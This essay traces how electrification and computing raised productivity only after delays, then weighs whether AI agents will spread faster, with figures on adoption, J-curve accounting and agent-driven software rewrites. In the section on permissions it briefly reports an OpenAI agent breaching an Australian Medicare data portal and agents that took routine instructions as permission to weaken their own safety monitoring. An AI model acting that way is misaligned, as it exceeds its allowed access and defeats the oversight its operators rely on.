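In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine (Devine, *From Shafts to Wires*, 1983). It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was running, and turning them used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. When a main shaft broke, a whole room stopped work.

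Manufacturers probably first drove machines with electricity in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power. At first they replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. During the 1890s some owners grouped their machines and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft, so they could switch off an idle department. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up at most about 3 percent of the cost of a product, so this saved less than 1 percent of the total.

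The large gains came from what engineers called unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could place machines in the order of the work, so materials traveled shorter distances. With no shafts or belts overhead, they could install cranes and better lighting. They could also extend a building without stopping production. The US Government Printing Office added 40 presses without adding floor area. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same machines, workers and floor space. Those manufacturers were enthusiasts speaking to other engineers, so the typical factory probably gained less, but even a tenth of that gain would have been worth more than the coal.

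Unit drive, with a separate motor for each machine, took about 25 years to become common. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving the same machines in a group. Toolmakers had to redesign lathes and drills built to run from a belt. Electricity was also hard to buy, and in 1909 most factory motors still ran on power the factory generated itself. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to old buildings, which owners had no reason to abandon while they still worked. Most owners waited until they needed a new plant and then designed it around motors. One shoe factory in Maine was still using overhead shafts in 1962.

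Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Output per hour rose by 72 percent in that decade, according to figures Devine compiled. Output per unit of capital, which had fallen by half over the previous 40 years, rose by half. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause.

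The economic historian Paul David (1989), in *Computer And Dynamo*, wrote that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos (electric generators) “everywhere but in the economic statistics”. A year later he noted that electrification had no effect on manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power station opened. He expected computers to follow a similar course.

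The 25 years between the first unit drives and their general use are a better measure than four decades of how long manufacturers took to use electricity well. For the first twenty of those forty years, factories had too little electricity for it to have much effect. Motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Productivity surged in the decade after motors passed the halfway mark.

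### Objections to the comparison

Triplett (1998) doubted that electricity was a useful guide to computers because the prices of the two had fallen at such different rates. Computing power became more than two thousand times cheaper in its first 45 years, while electricity prices began to fall only in the fourth decade. Mill owners with working water wheels therefore kept them, and the early buyers of electric power were often new plants in places that water power could not reach. Computers got cheap so quickly that offices soon threw out their mechanical calculators. After that, Triplett argued, each fall in price made computers worth using for less valuable jobs. On this view the most valuable uses come first, so there are no delayed gains to wait for.

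Triplett's argument is persuasive about the timetable but weaker about the gains. The productivity revival of 1995 to 2004 was already under way when he wrote. Cheaper computers explain why firms bought more of them, but not why total factor productivity also sped up outside the technology industries. Firms slowly learning to use their computers would produce that pattern. David later published further evidence against the skeptics.

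David and Wright themselves attributed only part of the 1920s productivity surge to electricity. The First World War and then the laws of 1921 and 1924 ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers had a new reason to save labor and keep experienced staff. Henry Ford's assembly line also spread in those years. Some of the surge would probably have happened without unit drive.

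Evidence from other countries fits the analogy less well. In *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou compared electricity use in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They found no general boost to productivity, and the gains varied widely between countries and industries. Manufacturers in all five countries could buy electric motors, so if motors raised productivity automatically after a delay, all five should have had something like the American surge. The comparison is consistent with the idea that gains depend on what users build around a technology, but it undermines forecasts that treat the gains as certain and only their date as unknown.

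### What users have to invent

Economists call electricity and computers general-purpose technologies. In a 1995 paper, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined these as technologies that many industries use, that keep improving, and that prompt further inventions in the industries that use them. They described most of them as "enabling technologies", which open up opportunities without providing a finished solution. For example, electric motors made better factory layouts possible, but someone still had to work out those layouts.

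A better motor makes it worth redesigning the lathe, and a better lathe makes more factories want motors. But neither maker collects the other's profits, so each invests less than would be best for both and has a reason to wait for the other. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products for unit drive. The Detroit Edison Company, which sold electricity, worked around this problem in 1905 by lending motors to manufacturers and doing the engineering for free.

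David and Wright noted that other economists had extended the list of general-purpose technologies to include inventions from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and worried that the term was being applied too broadly. The term is also much easier to apply once a technology's users have invented things with it.

Bresnahan and another economist, Shane Greenstein, used the term co-invention for the work users must do to fit a technology to their own needs. It is the most demanding part of complementary investment. A firm can buy other parts, such as training for 50 clerks on a new program, but it has to work out for itself which approvals an order still needs when everyone can see it on a screen.

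In a 1996 paper for the Brookings Institution, Bresnahan and Greenstein studied how organizations moved from mainframes, which are large central computers, to networks of personal computers and smaller shared machines. Sites with complex uses waited longest to switch, although the networks offered much cheaper computing and price alone would have led the biggest users to move first. Engineers who used a mainframe for calculations could move their programs with little effect on anyone else. But an insurer whose claims, billing and accounts all ran through one system had to rewrite software that its staff had been amending for years and change the procedures of every department that relied on it, so the price of the hardware was a minor consideration.

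Waiting was often sensible because a firm that held back could learn from others' mistakes or buy a ready-made program once a software company had written one. But if all the organizations with the most complicated work wait, the most valuable uses can arrive last, the opposite of what Triplett expected. Greenstein and his colleagues found the same division between email and rebuilt processes in the web's early years.

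Some of the change comes through new firms, just as unit drive came largely through new factories. In 1998, firms that had first hired staff in 1978 or later supplied 42 percent of US payroll jobs, according to Esposito and Zhang. Much of this would have happened without computers, since firms are always opening and closing, but the figure gives an idea of how long firms with no old habits take to make up a large part of the economy.

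### Computers inside large firms

Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt tested for delayed gains in *Computing Productivity* (2003), using data on 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. They asked whether firms whose stock of computers grew faster also increased output faster, after allowing for their other inputs. They compared changes over one year, then over longer periods of up to seven years.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that over one year, computers added about as much to firms' output as their cost would predict. If computers account for 1 percent of a firm's costs, for example, increasing its stock of computers by 10 percent should raise output by about 0.1 percent. Over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times as large, or up to about 0.5 percent in this example. They concluded that firms with more computers had also been making slow and expensive changes to how they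 worked, and that the long-run figure included the gains from those changes.

The larger figure therefore includes the return on spending that accompanies computers. A firm that spends $1 million on computers and $4 million on retraining and redesign should expect a normal return on the full $5 million, which is five times the normal return if it is all credited to the computers. Errors in the data may also explain part of why the estimated effect is larger over longer periods. If a firm's stock of computers grows by 5 percent a year, but the recorded figure for any year can be 10 percent too high or too low, one-year changes are mostly noise, which makes computers look less useful than they are. Over seven years, growth adds up to about 40 percent and the same errors matter much less, so the estimated effect would rise even if firms had gained everything in the first year.

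Successful firms might also have bought more computers because they were growing. Triplett pointed out that gains within firms do not always raise national output, since some uses of computers only help a firm take business from its rivals. The study is good evidence that the firms that computerized most did better over several years, but it cannot show how much of the improvement the computers caused or how much of it the national accounts should have recorded.

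### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains how such investment affects official statistics. When a firm buys a machine, statisticians count it as the maker's output and the buyer's capital. When the firm's own staff spend six months redesigning its warehouse, statisticians count their wages as a cost and usually record no new asset. The missing output is investment, unlike the uncounted benefits people get from free apps.

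Growth accounting then makes two errors. It leaves the redesign work out of output, which lowers measured TFP while firms are increasing that work. It also leaves the finished redesign out of capital, so anything that the redesign later helps to produce appears as a gain in TFP that comes from nowhere. Putting the two errors together gives

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (*a* × growth of uncounted capital) − (*b* × growth of uncounted investment)

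where *a* is the income that the uncounted capital earns, as a share of output, and *b* is uncounted investment as a share of output.

Early on, uncounted investment grows fast and the capital it has built earns very little, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later, investment levels off while the capital keeps earning, so measured growth is too high. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises in a J shape. In the long run, the two errors cancel once investment and capital grow at the same rate.

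Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year with a fixed number of workers and machines. It diverts 2 units of effort to redesigning work in the first year, 4 in the second and 4 in the third. Each unit of redesign permanently raises the amount the economy can produce by 0.15 units a year, starting the following year. In year two the economy can produce 100.3 units because of the first year's redesign, but it diverts 4 to further redesign, so statisticians record 96.3.

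| Year | True output | Uncounted redesign | Measured output | Growth of measured output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 2 | 98.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 100.3 | 4 | 96.3 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 100.9 | 4 | 96.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 101.5 | 0 | 101.5 | 4.7 |

True output never falls, and by year three it is rising by about 0.6 percent a year. Measured output slumps for two years and then booms. Someone who saw only year four would think productivity was growing eight times as fast as it was. The formula gives the same answer. In year four, returns from the redesigned processes rise by 0.6 and uncounted investment falls by 4, which adds 4.6 units to measured output on a base of 96.9, or 4.7 percent. True TFP does not change, because the extra output comes from added capital.

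Over the first three years, measured output falls short of 100 by a total of 8.8 units. It then exceeds 100 by 1.5 units a year, so the economy does not make up the shortfall until year nine.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated uncounted investment from companies' market values because it can't be observed directly. If one firm owns $1 million more software than another with the same other recorded assets, and investors value it at $3 million more, the extra $2 million presumably reflects training and redesigned work that came with the software. In their 2018 working paper, each dollar of past research spending was associated with $1.85 to $2.98 of market value, depending on the method. An earlier study put the figure for computers at up to about $12, with a wide margin of error.

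Adjusting for the investment that accompanied computer hardware and software puts US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 at 15.9 percent above the official level. Software accounted for more of the difference than hardware. The gap was 11.3 percent at the end of 2004, so official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017. Even if they had missed nothing before 2004, this understatement would explain only about a fifth of the slowdown in productivity growth after that year.

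The gap between measured and true productivity was still widening in 2017, decades after firms began buying software. In the J-curve model, measured productivity growth overtakes true growth only once uncounted investment is growing more slowly than the capital it has built up, and the model does not predict when that will happen. The estimate also depends on investors pricing companies correctly. A company with a profitable monopoly and a lot of software would seem to own a large amount of uncounted capital, even though investors are paying for the monopoly.

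### Industrial AI in American factories

The most direct test for AI comes from manufacturing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau surveys from 2017 and 2021 to study factories that had adopted AI for industrial uses, such as machine vision. Their productivity and profits fell in the short run. They also accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and reduced their workforces, as would be expected if they were reorganizing production. Factories that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others.

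These losses are real costs, such as a pile of unfinished parts and a lower profit, whereas the slump in the J-curve model exists only in the statistics. In the December 2025 version of their paper, McElheran and colleagues attribute the early losses to costly adjustment, "not just mismeasurement". The losses were concentrated among older businesses, which fits the experience of factories built around a central shaft.

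The size of the loss is uncertain. According to MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, adopters' productivity was 1.33 percentage points lower in a standard comparison and as much as 60 points lower when the researchers corrected for the tendency of firms that expect the most from AI to adopt it first. Because that range is so wide, the study is much better evidence that a loss occurred than of its size. One of the researchers, Brynjolfsson, also helped develop the J-curve theory, so the study is not a fully independent test of it.

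The later gains apply only to factories that survived the early losses. If ten factories that each produce 100 units adopt AI, and three close while the other seven grow to 120 units, the survivors' output rises by 20 percent but the group's total falls from 1,000 to 840. Part of the average recovery could come from weaker adopters closing.

The study also predates chatbots and agents. Factories had to connect industrial AI to physical equipment, which probably makes adjustment slower than it is for office software. Few had made much use of AI by the end of the study period. McElheran, Yang and colleagues reported in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026) that only 22.8 percent of about 28,500 surveyed plants used any AI as of 2021, and the share was far lower after allowing for how intensively they used it. Plants with cloud computing, predictive analytics and structured management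 of production were more likely to use AI, while older on-site computer systems made less difference. This suggests that AI, too, needs earlier investments, though better-run plants may simply adopt more of everything.

### Telling a J-curve from a technology that does not pay

A J-curve and a failure look almost the same at first. If the redesign in the worked example had been useless, measured output would have been 98, 96 and 96 in the first three years, instead of 98, 96.3 and 96.9. Ordinary errors in national statistics could hide differences that small. In year four, firms would have given up and gone back to producing 100, raising measured output by 4.2 percent, nearly as much as the 4.7 percent in the successful case. A rebound is therefore weak evidence of success, which depends on whether output ends up above where it would have been without the technology.

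Mixed results are more likely than complete success or failure. Triplett cites a 1998 Wall Street Journal report that companies abandoned 42 percent of their information technology projects before completion. If 40 percent of the redesign in the example had failed in the same way, measured output in year four would have been 100.9, and the economy would not have made up its earlier losses until year fourteen.

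Anyone can defend a disappointing technology by saying its gains will come later. In 2019, a supporter of Alexa could have called the losses at Amazon's devices division the bottom of a J-curve. That claim is testable only if supporters say in advance what firms are building, how large the gain should be, and when it should arrive.

Evidence from inside firms can help show whether a J-curve is under way before national figures do. If it is, firms should be retraining staff and changing procedures, and early adopters should be doing better than recent ones. The comparison has to include firms that closed or gave up the technology. If the technology is not profitable, firms will tend to cancel subscriptions and return to their old methods, and early adopters will have no advantage.

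Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson also checked whether hidden investment in AI could plausibly be large enough to explain slower growth. They estimated that in 2017 the slowdown had left the United States about $107 billion a year short, while companies were spending $26 billion to $39 billion on AI. For AI to explain the whole shortfall, each dollar of that spending would have needed another $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment. They thought this possible for 2017 but not for the earlier years of the slowdown, when firms were spending much less on AI.

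In an economy of about $30 trillion, roughly the size of the United States today, uncounted investment would have to rise by about $300 billion to hide one percentage point of growth for a year. That is nearly $1,900 for each of 160 million workers, or roughly the cost of a week's work. Hiding another point the next year would take a second week on top of the first. Surveys that asked workers how much time they spend learning new tools and redesigning their jobs could show whether uncounted investment is rising on that scale.

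## Whether agents are spreading faster than earlier interfaces

No survey yet counts the workers who use agents, so the comparison has to begin with generative AI in general. In the spring of 2026, 45 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs. That was either seven or three and a half years after the first usable product, depending on which product counts as the first. Researchers who start from different products disagree about whether AI is spreading unusually fast.

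### The same figures on three clocks

Esposito and Zhang compare technologies by dividing the early history of each into a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. For computing, these are the microprocessor of 1971, the personal computers that three companies sold from 1977, and the IBM PC of 1981. For AI, they are AlexNet, an image-recognition program from November 2012; GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in February 2019; and ChatGPT, from November 2022. For electricity, the stages run from the first central power station in 1882 to the power line from Niagara Falls in 1896. The internet has a single starting point, its opening to business in 1995.

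| Technology and level reached | Years from breakthrough | Years from first usable product | Years from mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, 46% of workers in 1993 | 22 | 16 | 12 |
| Internet, 42% of workers in 2001 | – | 6 | – |
| Generative AI, 45% of workers in 2026 | 13.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Electric motors, 53% of factory power in 1919 | 37 | 23 | – |

Generative AI reached this level faster than the computer did, by a margin that depends on the start date. It was 1.6 times as fast counting from the breakthroughs, 2.2 times from the first usable products and 3.4 times from the mass standards. It was slightly slower than the internet if AI's start date is the release of GPT-2, and much faster if it is the release of ChatGPT. Esposito and Zhang count from the first usable products, so they call AI's spread at work "fast but not without precedent".

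GPT-2 is a poor match for the computers of 1977. People bought those machines and did their bookkeeping on them, whereas few people outside research used GPT-2, which mostly continued passages of text, often incoherently. GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to software developers in June 2020, is a better match. Counting from then, generative AI took six years, the same as the internet. ChatGPT is too late a starting point, because the 1995 date for the internet does not mark a single product that suddenly made it popular. Counting from the release of Netscape's browser in December 1994, the internet took a little under seven years. Generative AI has probably spread through workplaces between one and two times as fast as the internet.

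In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor raised two objections to comparisons of adoption rates. A personal computer was expensive and a chatbot is free to try, so equal adoption rates don't show equal commitment. The comparisons also ignore how many hours people use each technology. Both objections are sound, and the second changes the result. According to Esposito and Zhang, electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara line opened. Seven years after GPT-2, workers were using generative AI in about 6 percent of their hours. If we count from ChatGPT instead, AI is only slightly ahead, since motors supplied just under 5 percent of factory power three years after the Niagara line opened. A share of power and a share of hours are different measures, but in depth of use AI looks more like electricity than like the internet.

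The start date matters even more for agents. By July 2026, one in five American workers had delegated a task to AI. That was 15 months after OpenAI released Codex and more than three years after the release of AutoGPT, a free program from the spring of 2023 that gave a language model a goal and let it keep working by itself. AutoGPT rarely finished anything useful, so Codex is the fairer starting point. But the one in five probably includes people who used only a chatbot. Codex had been gaining users at nearly 40 percent a month. If 1 percent of a group used it in June 2026 and the share kept growing that fast, it would pass 100 percent in August 2027, so the growth has to slow within about a year, though it is unknown where it will level off.

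### Trends across many technologies

When AI is compared with only two or three other technologies, the result depends heavily on which ones are chosen. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses a longer list and fits a trend to US household technologies since electricity. Among technologies that reached 70 percent of households, those that appeared around 1900 took about 40 years to get there, and those that appeared around 2000 took about 17. Extended to 2022, the trend predicts that ChatGPT would take about 8 years to reach 10 percent of Americans, 10.5 years to reach 30 percent and 13 to reach 70 percent. By Epoch AI's estimate, 10 percent of the US population used it weekly after just under two years, and 30 percent did about six months later.

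Most objections would not close the gap. Weekly use by individuals is a stricter measure than household ownership, so the comparison, if anything, understates how much faster ChatGPT spread. Counting from GPT-3's release would add only about two years. The figure for American users is rough because Epoch AI estimated it from the US share of visits to ChatGPT's website.

The evidence for the trend is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Epoch AI kept only technologies that reached all of its thresholds up to 70 percent, which leaves out every product that stalled earlier, as smart speakers did at about a third of the population. It also acknowledges that consumer electronics may be the wrong reference class for AI. If adoption time kept falling in a straight line from 40 years in 1900 to 17 in 2000, it would reach zero in about 2074, so the trend cannot continue for long. The time to reach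 10 percent of households did not fall over the century. Only the later spread, from the first enthusiasts to everyone else, got faster, and agents have not reached that stage yet.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) measured how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived sooner. This delay doesn't include the time a technology takes to spread within a country, so the 45 years cannot be compared with Epoch AI's 17.

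*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the UN's intellectual property agency, extended the method to 31 technologies and 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years, but it was 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks, which looks like a sharp acceleration.

Part of the apparent acceleration again comes from the choice of start dates. Fink and colleagues date 4G from 2009, when a Norwegian company began selling it. They date solar power from a 1954 laboratory cell, which gives a lag of 56 years, and electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, which gives a lag of 37 years. Counting from a commercial launch makes a technology seem to spread faster than counting from a laboratory. The 4G figures also count people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. The acceleration is probably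 real, since the internet took less than half as long as the personal computer and neither is dated from a commercial launch, but it is smaller than the 2-year figure implies.

Agents reach most countries with almost no lag, because people there can open one on the day a company releases it. But how much people use them can still differ widely between countries. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies used the technologies they had adopted only 53 percent as intensively as rich ones did. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found a much wider gap for Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Per working-age person, Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as the world average and Nigeria used it a fifth as much, a ratio of 23 to 1. Claude is one company's product and popular with programmers, so the ratio for AI in general may be smaller.

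Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow the usual S-curve once depth of use is included. The amount of electricity each home uses, for example, can keep rising for decades after nearly every home has it. So even if the share of workers using AI levels off soon, as internet use at work did in 2001, the amount of work that AI does could keep growing.

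### Reasons to expect agents to spread quickly

Offices need little new equipment to use agents. Appel and colleagues, most of whom work for Anthropic, attribute AI's quick adoption partly to the fact that it runs on existing digital systems and people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. By contrast, a factory owner who wanted a motor on every machine had to buy the motors. The new hardware for agents sits in data centers, and US private investment in AI, which helps pay for it, rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, according to Esposito and Zhang. Customers don't have to wait for hardware to be delivered, but they could face higher prices or usage limits if suppliers run short of capacity.

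Agents also get better after a customer has adopted them, whereas the owner of a 1900 motor had to buy another to get a better one. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Epoch AI found that customers moved almost all their paid use of Anthropic's models to the newest version within two months. But a firm that has spent months learning where an agent makes mistakes has to learn this again for the next version, and a firm that expects a far better agent next year has a reason to put off redesigning its work around the current one.

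New firms may adopt agents fastest, since they have no old procedures to change. Esposito and Zhang cite two 2026 studies of business formation. Marchesi and Tang found that business formation rose by more than 10 percent after ChatGPT's release in industries where AI can help with starting a company, and Bena, Bian and Giannetti found about 20 percent more start-ups in industries exposed to AI. But government data through early 2026 show no more hiring at newly opened workplaces in the industries most exposed to language models than in others. Firms founded after the first personal computers took two decades to employ two-fifths of American workers, and a 10 or 20 percent rise in start-ups would shorten such a period only modestly.

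The same payroll data offer an indirect test of how fast AI has been changing work. Esposito and Zhang modeled an economy in which AI becomes 50 percent more efficient at turning computing power into work. If every firm got the full gain at once, employers would immediately cut paid hours by about 4.6 percent. If the gain took two years to spread and firms were slow to find new sales, hours would dip by 1.1 to 1.9 percent. If it took five years or more, the dip would stay under 1 percent, too small to see. No dip was visible in the data through the first quarter of 2026. If the model is roughly right, the gain did not arrive suddenly, but the two economists acknowledge that the data fit a slow spread and no effect equally well. The data also end before the spring of 2026, when OpenAI's customers began using agents much more.

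### Can agents do the complementary work?

The most important argument that agents will spread faster is that they can do some of their own installation. Earlier interfaces were delayed while people rewrote old software, and firms in big cities adopted advanced uses of the web sooner partly because they could hire people with the skills. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with observing that AI might do the work of those skilled people. If so, agents could face a shorter delay than computers and the web did.

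In May 2026, Jarred Sumner had AI agents translate Bun from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Bun, which he created, runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Zig leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused a steady stream of crashes. Rust catches many of those mistakes automatically. The agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000 at list prices (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. At $300,000 an engineer, they would have cost more than five times as much as the AI, leaving out Sumner's own time.

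Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents traced how the program used every piece of memory. He tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, the agents began overwriting one another's work, and he had to change their instructions. At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once. One agent wrote each file, and two others that had not seen its reasoning checked it for errors. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the writing took about two days, after which nothing worked and the agents had roughly 1,600 compiler errors to fix. Most of the remaining time went to passing Bun's tests on every type of computer Bun supports.

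Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, said those tests were crucial to making the new version possible. They check Bun's behavior more than a million times, and because they are written in another language, they worked on the new version without changes. The agents therefore had an exact definition of success and could measure their work against it automatically. The new version still introduced 19 known errors. Sumner's team fixed these and the problems found in 11 rounds of security review. Anthropic has used the new version inside Claude Code since 17 June, and Willison reports that hardly anyone noticed.

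GitHub's project was larger and slower. Its engineer Stephen Toub led a rewrite of the software that runs GitHub's Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) describes a rewrite of that size as unaffordable before agents. Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and $120,000 of AI use. It also corrects GitHub's claim that one engineer did it with a team of agents. Teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other programs, but no person read all of the code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 batches of changes, an average of more than 6,000 lines each.

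*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), published in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports the lead engineer's estimate that the same job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. By that estimate, the agents were roughly four to seven times as fast in calendar time, compared with more than thirty times for Bun. Differences between the programs may explain some of this gap. But GitHub also replaced its software piece by piece while continuing to release new versions, whereas Sumner replaced his all at once. Most companies would have to work GitHub's way, because they need to keep systems such as billing running during the change.

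Both estimates of the time saved come from engineers whose employers sell agents, Anthropic in Sumner's case and Microsoft's GitHub in Toub's. However, the finished software is public and in daily use, so readers don't have to take their word that the work was done. A migration done before agents also makes the savings believable. The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* describes how around ten engineers at the software company Sentry took a year and a half to convert 95,000 lines from one language to a close relative of it.

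A Microsoft job advertisement had set a goal of one engineer rewriting a million lines in one month. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, Arie van Deursen, a professor of software engineering, called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernize a system of several million lines in months. Sumner's port of Bun added about a million lines in 11 days, so the advertised pace is possible in at least one case. But Sumner could explain Bun to an agent in three hours because he had created it. Van Deursen was worried about the old systems of banks and governments, which may have few tests and nobody left who wrote them.

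The ports also left out the hardest part of complementary investment. Users of Bun didn't notice the port because they did not have to change anything. Similarly, a factory that swapped its engine for a motor but kept its shafts and belts changed little else, and it saved little. Suppose a hospital group needs 24 months to replace its billing system: 10 to write the software, 4 to test it on real bills, 4 to get approvals and 6 to train staff. If agents cut the writing to two weeks, the project still takes 14.5 months. That is a worthwhile saving of 40 percent, but 14.5 months is still far from 11 days. Agents could shorten the other stages too, by drafting training material or checking test bills, but neither port shows by how much.

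Sarma and colleagues proposed that forecasters should revise slow timelines once AI can complete several-week software projects by itself. Bun was a bigger project than that, but Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days and corrected the process when it went wrong, so whether it counts depends on how strictly one reads "by itself". The condition is also about what AI can do, which Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast does not depend on.

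### Permissions, checking and the next bottleneck

An agent can only work on what it can open, so someone has to decide what it may read, change and send. That decision became harder during 2026. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In October OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

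A security manager who reads such reports has good reason to restrict an agent's access, and each restriction means a person has to do more of the work. If the agent in the invoice example could not open the order system, the office manager would have to export the orders herself. It is too early to say whether the incidents have slowed adoption. The share of American businesses using AI hardly changed in the weeks after OpenAI's October disclosures, but that figure covers every kind of AI, and it would still include a firm that had cut its agents' permissions.

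Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. Their example is a tool from the hospital software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and sent doctors many false alarms. Buyers and regulators who remember such failures want evidence from real use, which they can get only through a period of cautious use.

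Utah has tried to set a schedule for easing that caution. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. At 50 patients a week, the AI would go from full supervision to spot checks in ten weeks, which suggests that approval need not take years.

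The pilot also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because Utah began by limiting the AI to a short list of creams and similar treatments, where mistakes do little harm. The state had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common drugs, but renewing a prescription is a smaller decision than writing the first one. If each new group of drugs needs its own pilot, the total time will depend mainly on how many pilots regulators can run at once. Liability is a separate obstacle, and supervising more patients won't remove it. A company that doesn't know whether it would have to pay when an AI's prescription injures a patient may keep a doctor in the process even after the regulator stops requiring one.

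Much of what an agent needs to know is not written down. A purchasing clerk may know that one supplier always rounds up its totals and that another must never get an automated email. Appel and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of supplying the right context limits how well AI handles complex work, and that some firms may need expensive work on their data and organization before they can use it fully. Patel points out that an AI can read a firm's files in minutes, but those files contain only what the firm has recorded. If nobody has written down that the supplier rounds up, the agent will learn it only if someone corrects its mistake and it retains the correction. The delay should therefore be shorter in firms that already write things down, which is perhaps another reason programmers, who keep detailed records of every change, adopted agents first.

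Speeding up one step of work also moves the backlog to the next. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average the scientists estimated that it saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown and about 25 percent said it had shrunk, so AI was changing how about two-thirds of them worked. The researchers concluded that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing. Google has an interest in these findings because it sells AI.

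A longer queue of untested ideas can still help a laboratory. If it can run only five experiments a month and AI raises its supply of ideas from ten to thirty, it can pick the best five of thirty. It gains more if it can tell in advance which ideas are good, and AI may help with that too. Demirer and colleagues found the same kind of bottleneck among programmers. The later stages of laboratory research involve growing cells or waiting for patients to respond to a drug, and an agent that works on a computer cannot speed up either.

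### Observations that would favor one side

The share of workers who use AI will soon stop being informative, because it is already near the level where internet use at work paused. Depth of use will be a better measure. Motors took five years to go from a tenth of factory power to a quarter. If AI did all or most of the work on a quarter of office tasks by 2028, it would be spreading much faster than motors did. If it were still below a tenth, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Software designers, who delegated the most in July 2026, were at only 10 percent.

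Rewrites at companies that do not sell AI would be a fairer test than Bun or GitHub. If an insurer replaced its claims system in months and changed its staff's procedures at the same time, that would be strong evidence that agents can do complementary work. A series of technically successful rewrites that left every procedure unchanged would be evidence against this. Any count of rewrites should include abandoned projects, because companies publicize the ones that work.

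If agents can do the work of programmers and consultants, who were easier to hire in cities, small firms and remote places should catch up in redesigning their work sooner than they did with the web. So far, though, large companies in McKinsey's survey are extending their lead over small ones, which suggests a delay instead.

Utah's pilot will produce evidence within months. If Nolla's AI passes its 500th patient and the state then adds riskier drugs on a similar schedule, regulators elsewhere will have a procedure they can copy, and the effort needed for checking will appear to fall quickly with experience. If a serious error sends the pilot back to full supervision, or if doctors keep reviewing every case for fear of lawsuits, the delay will have come from people's reluctance to rely on the AI, which new versions of the software cannot overcome by themselves.

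## What this implies for the timing of an economic transformation

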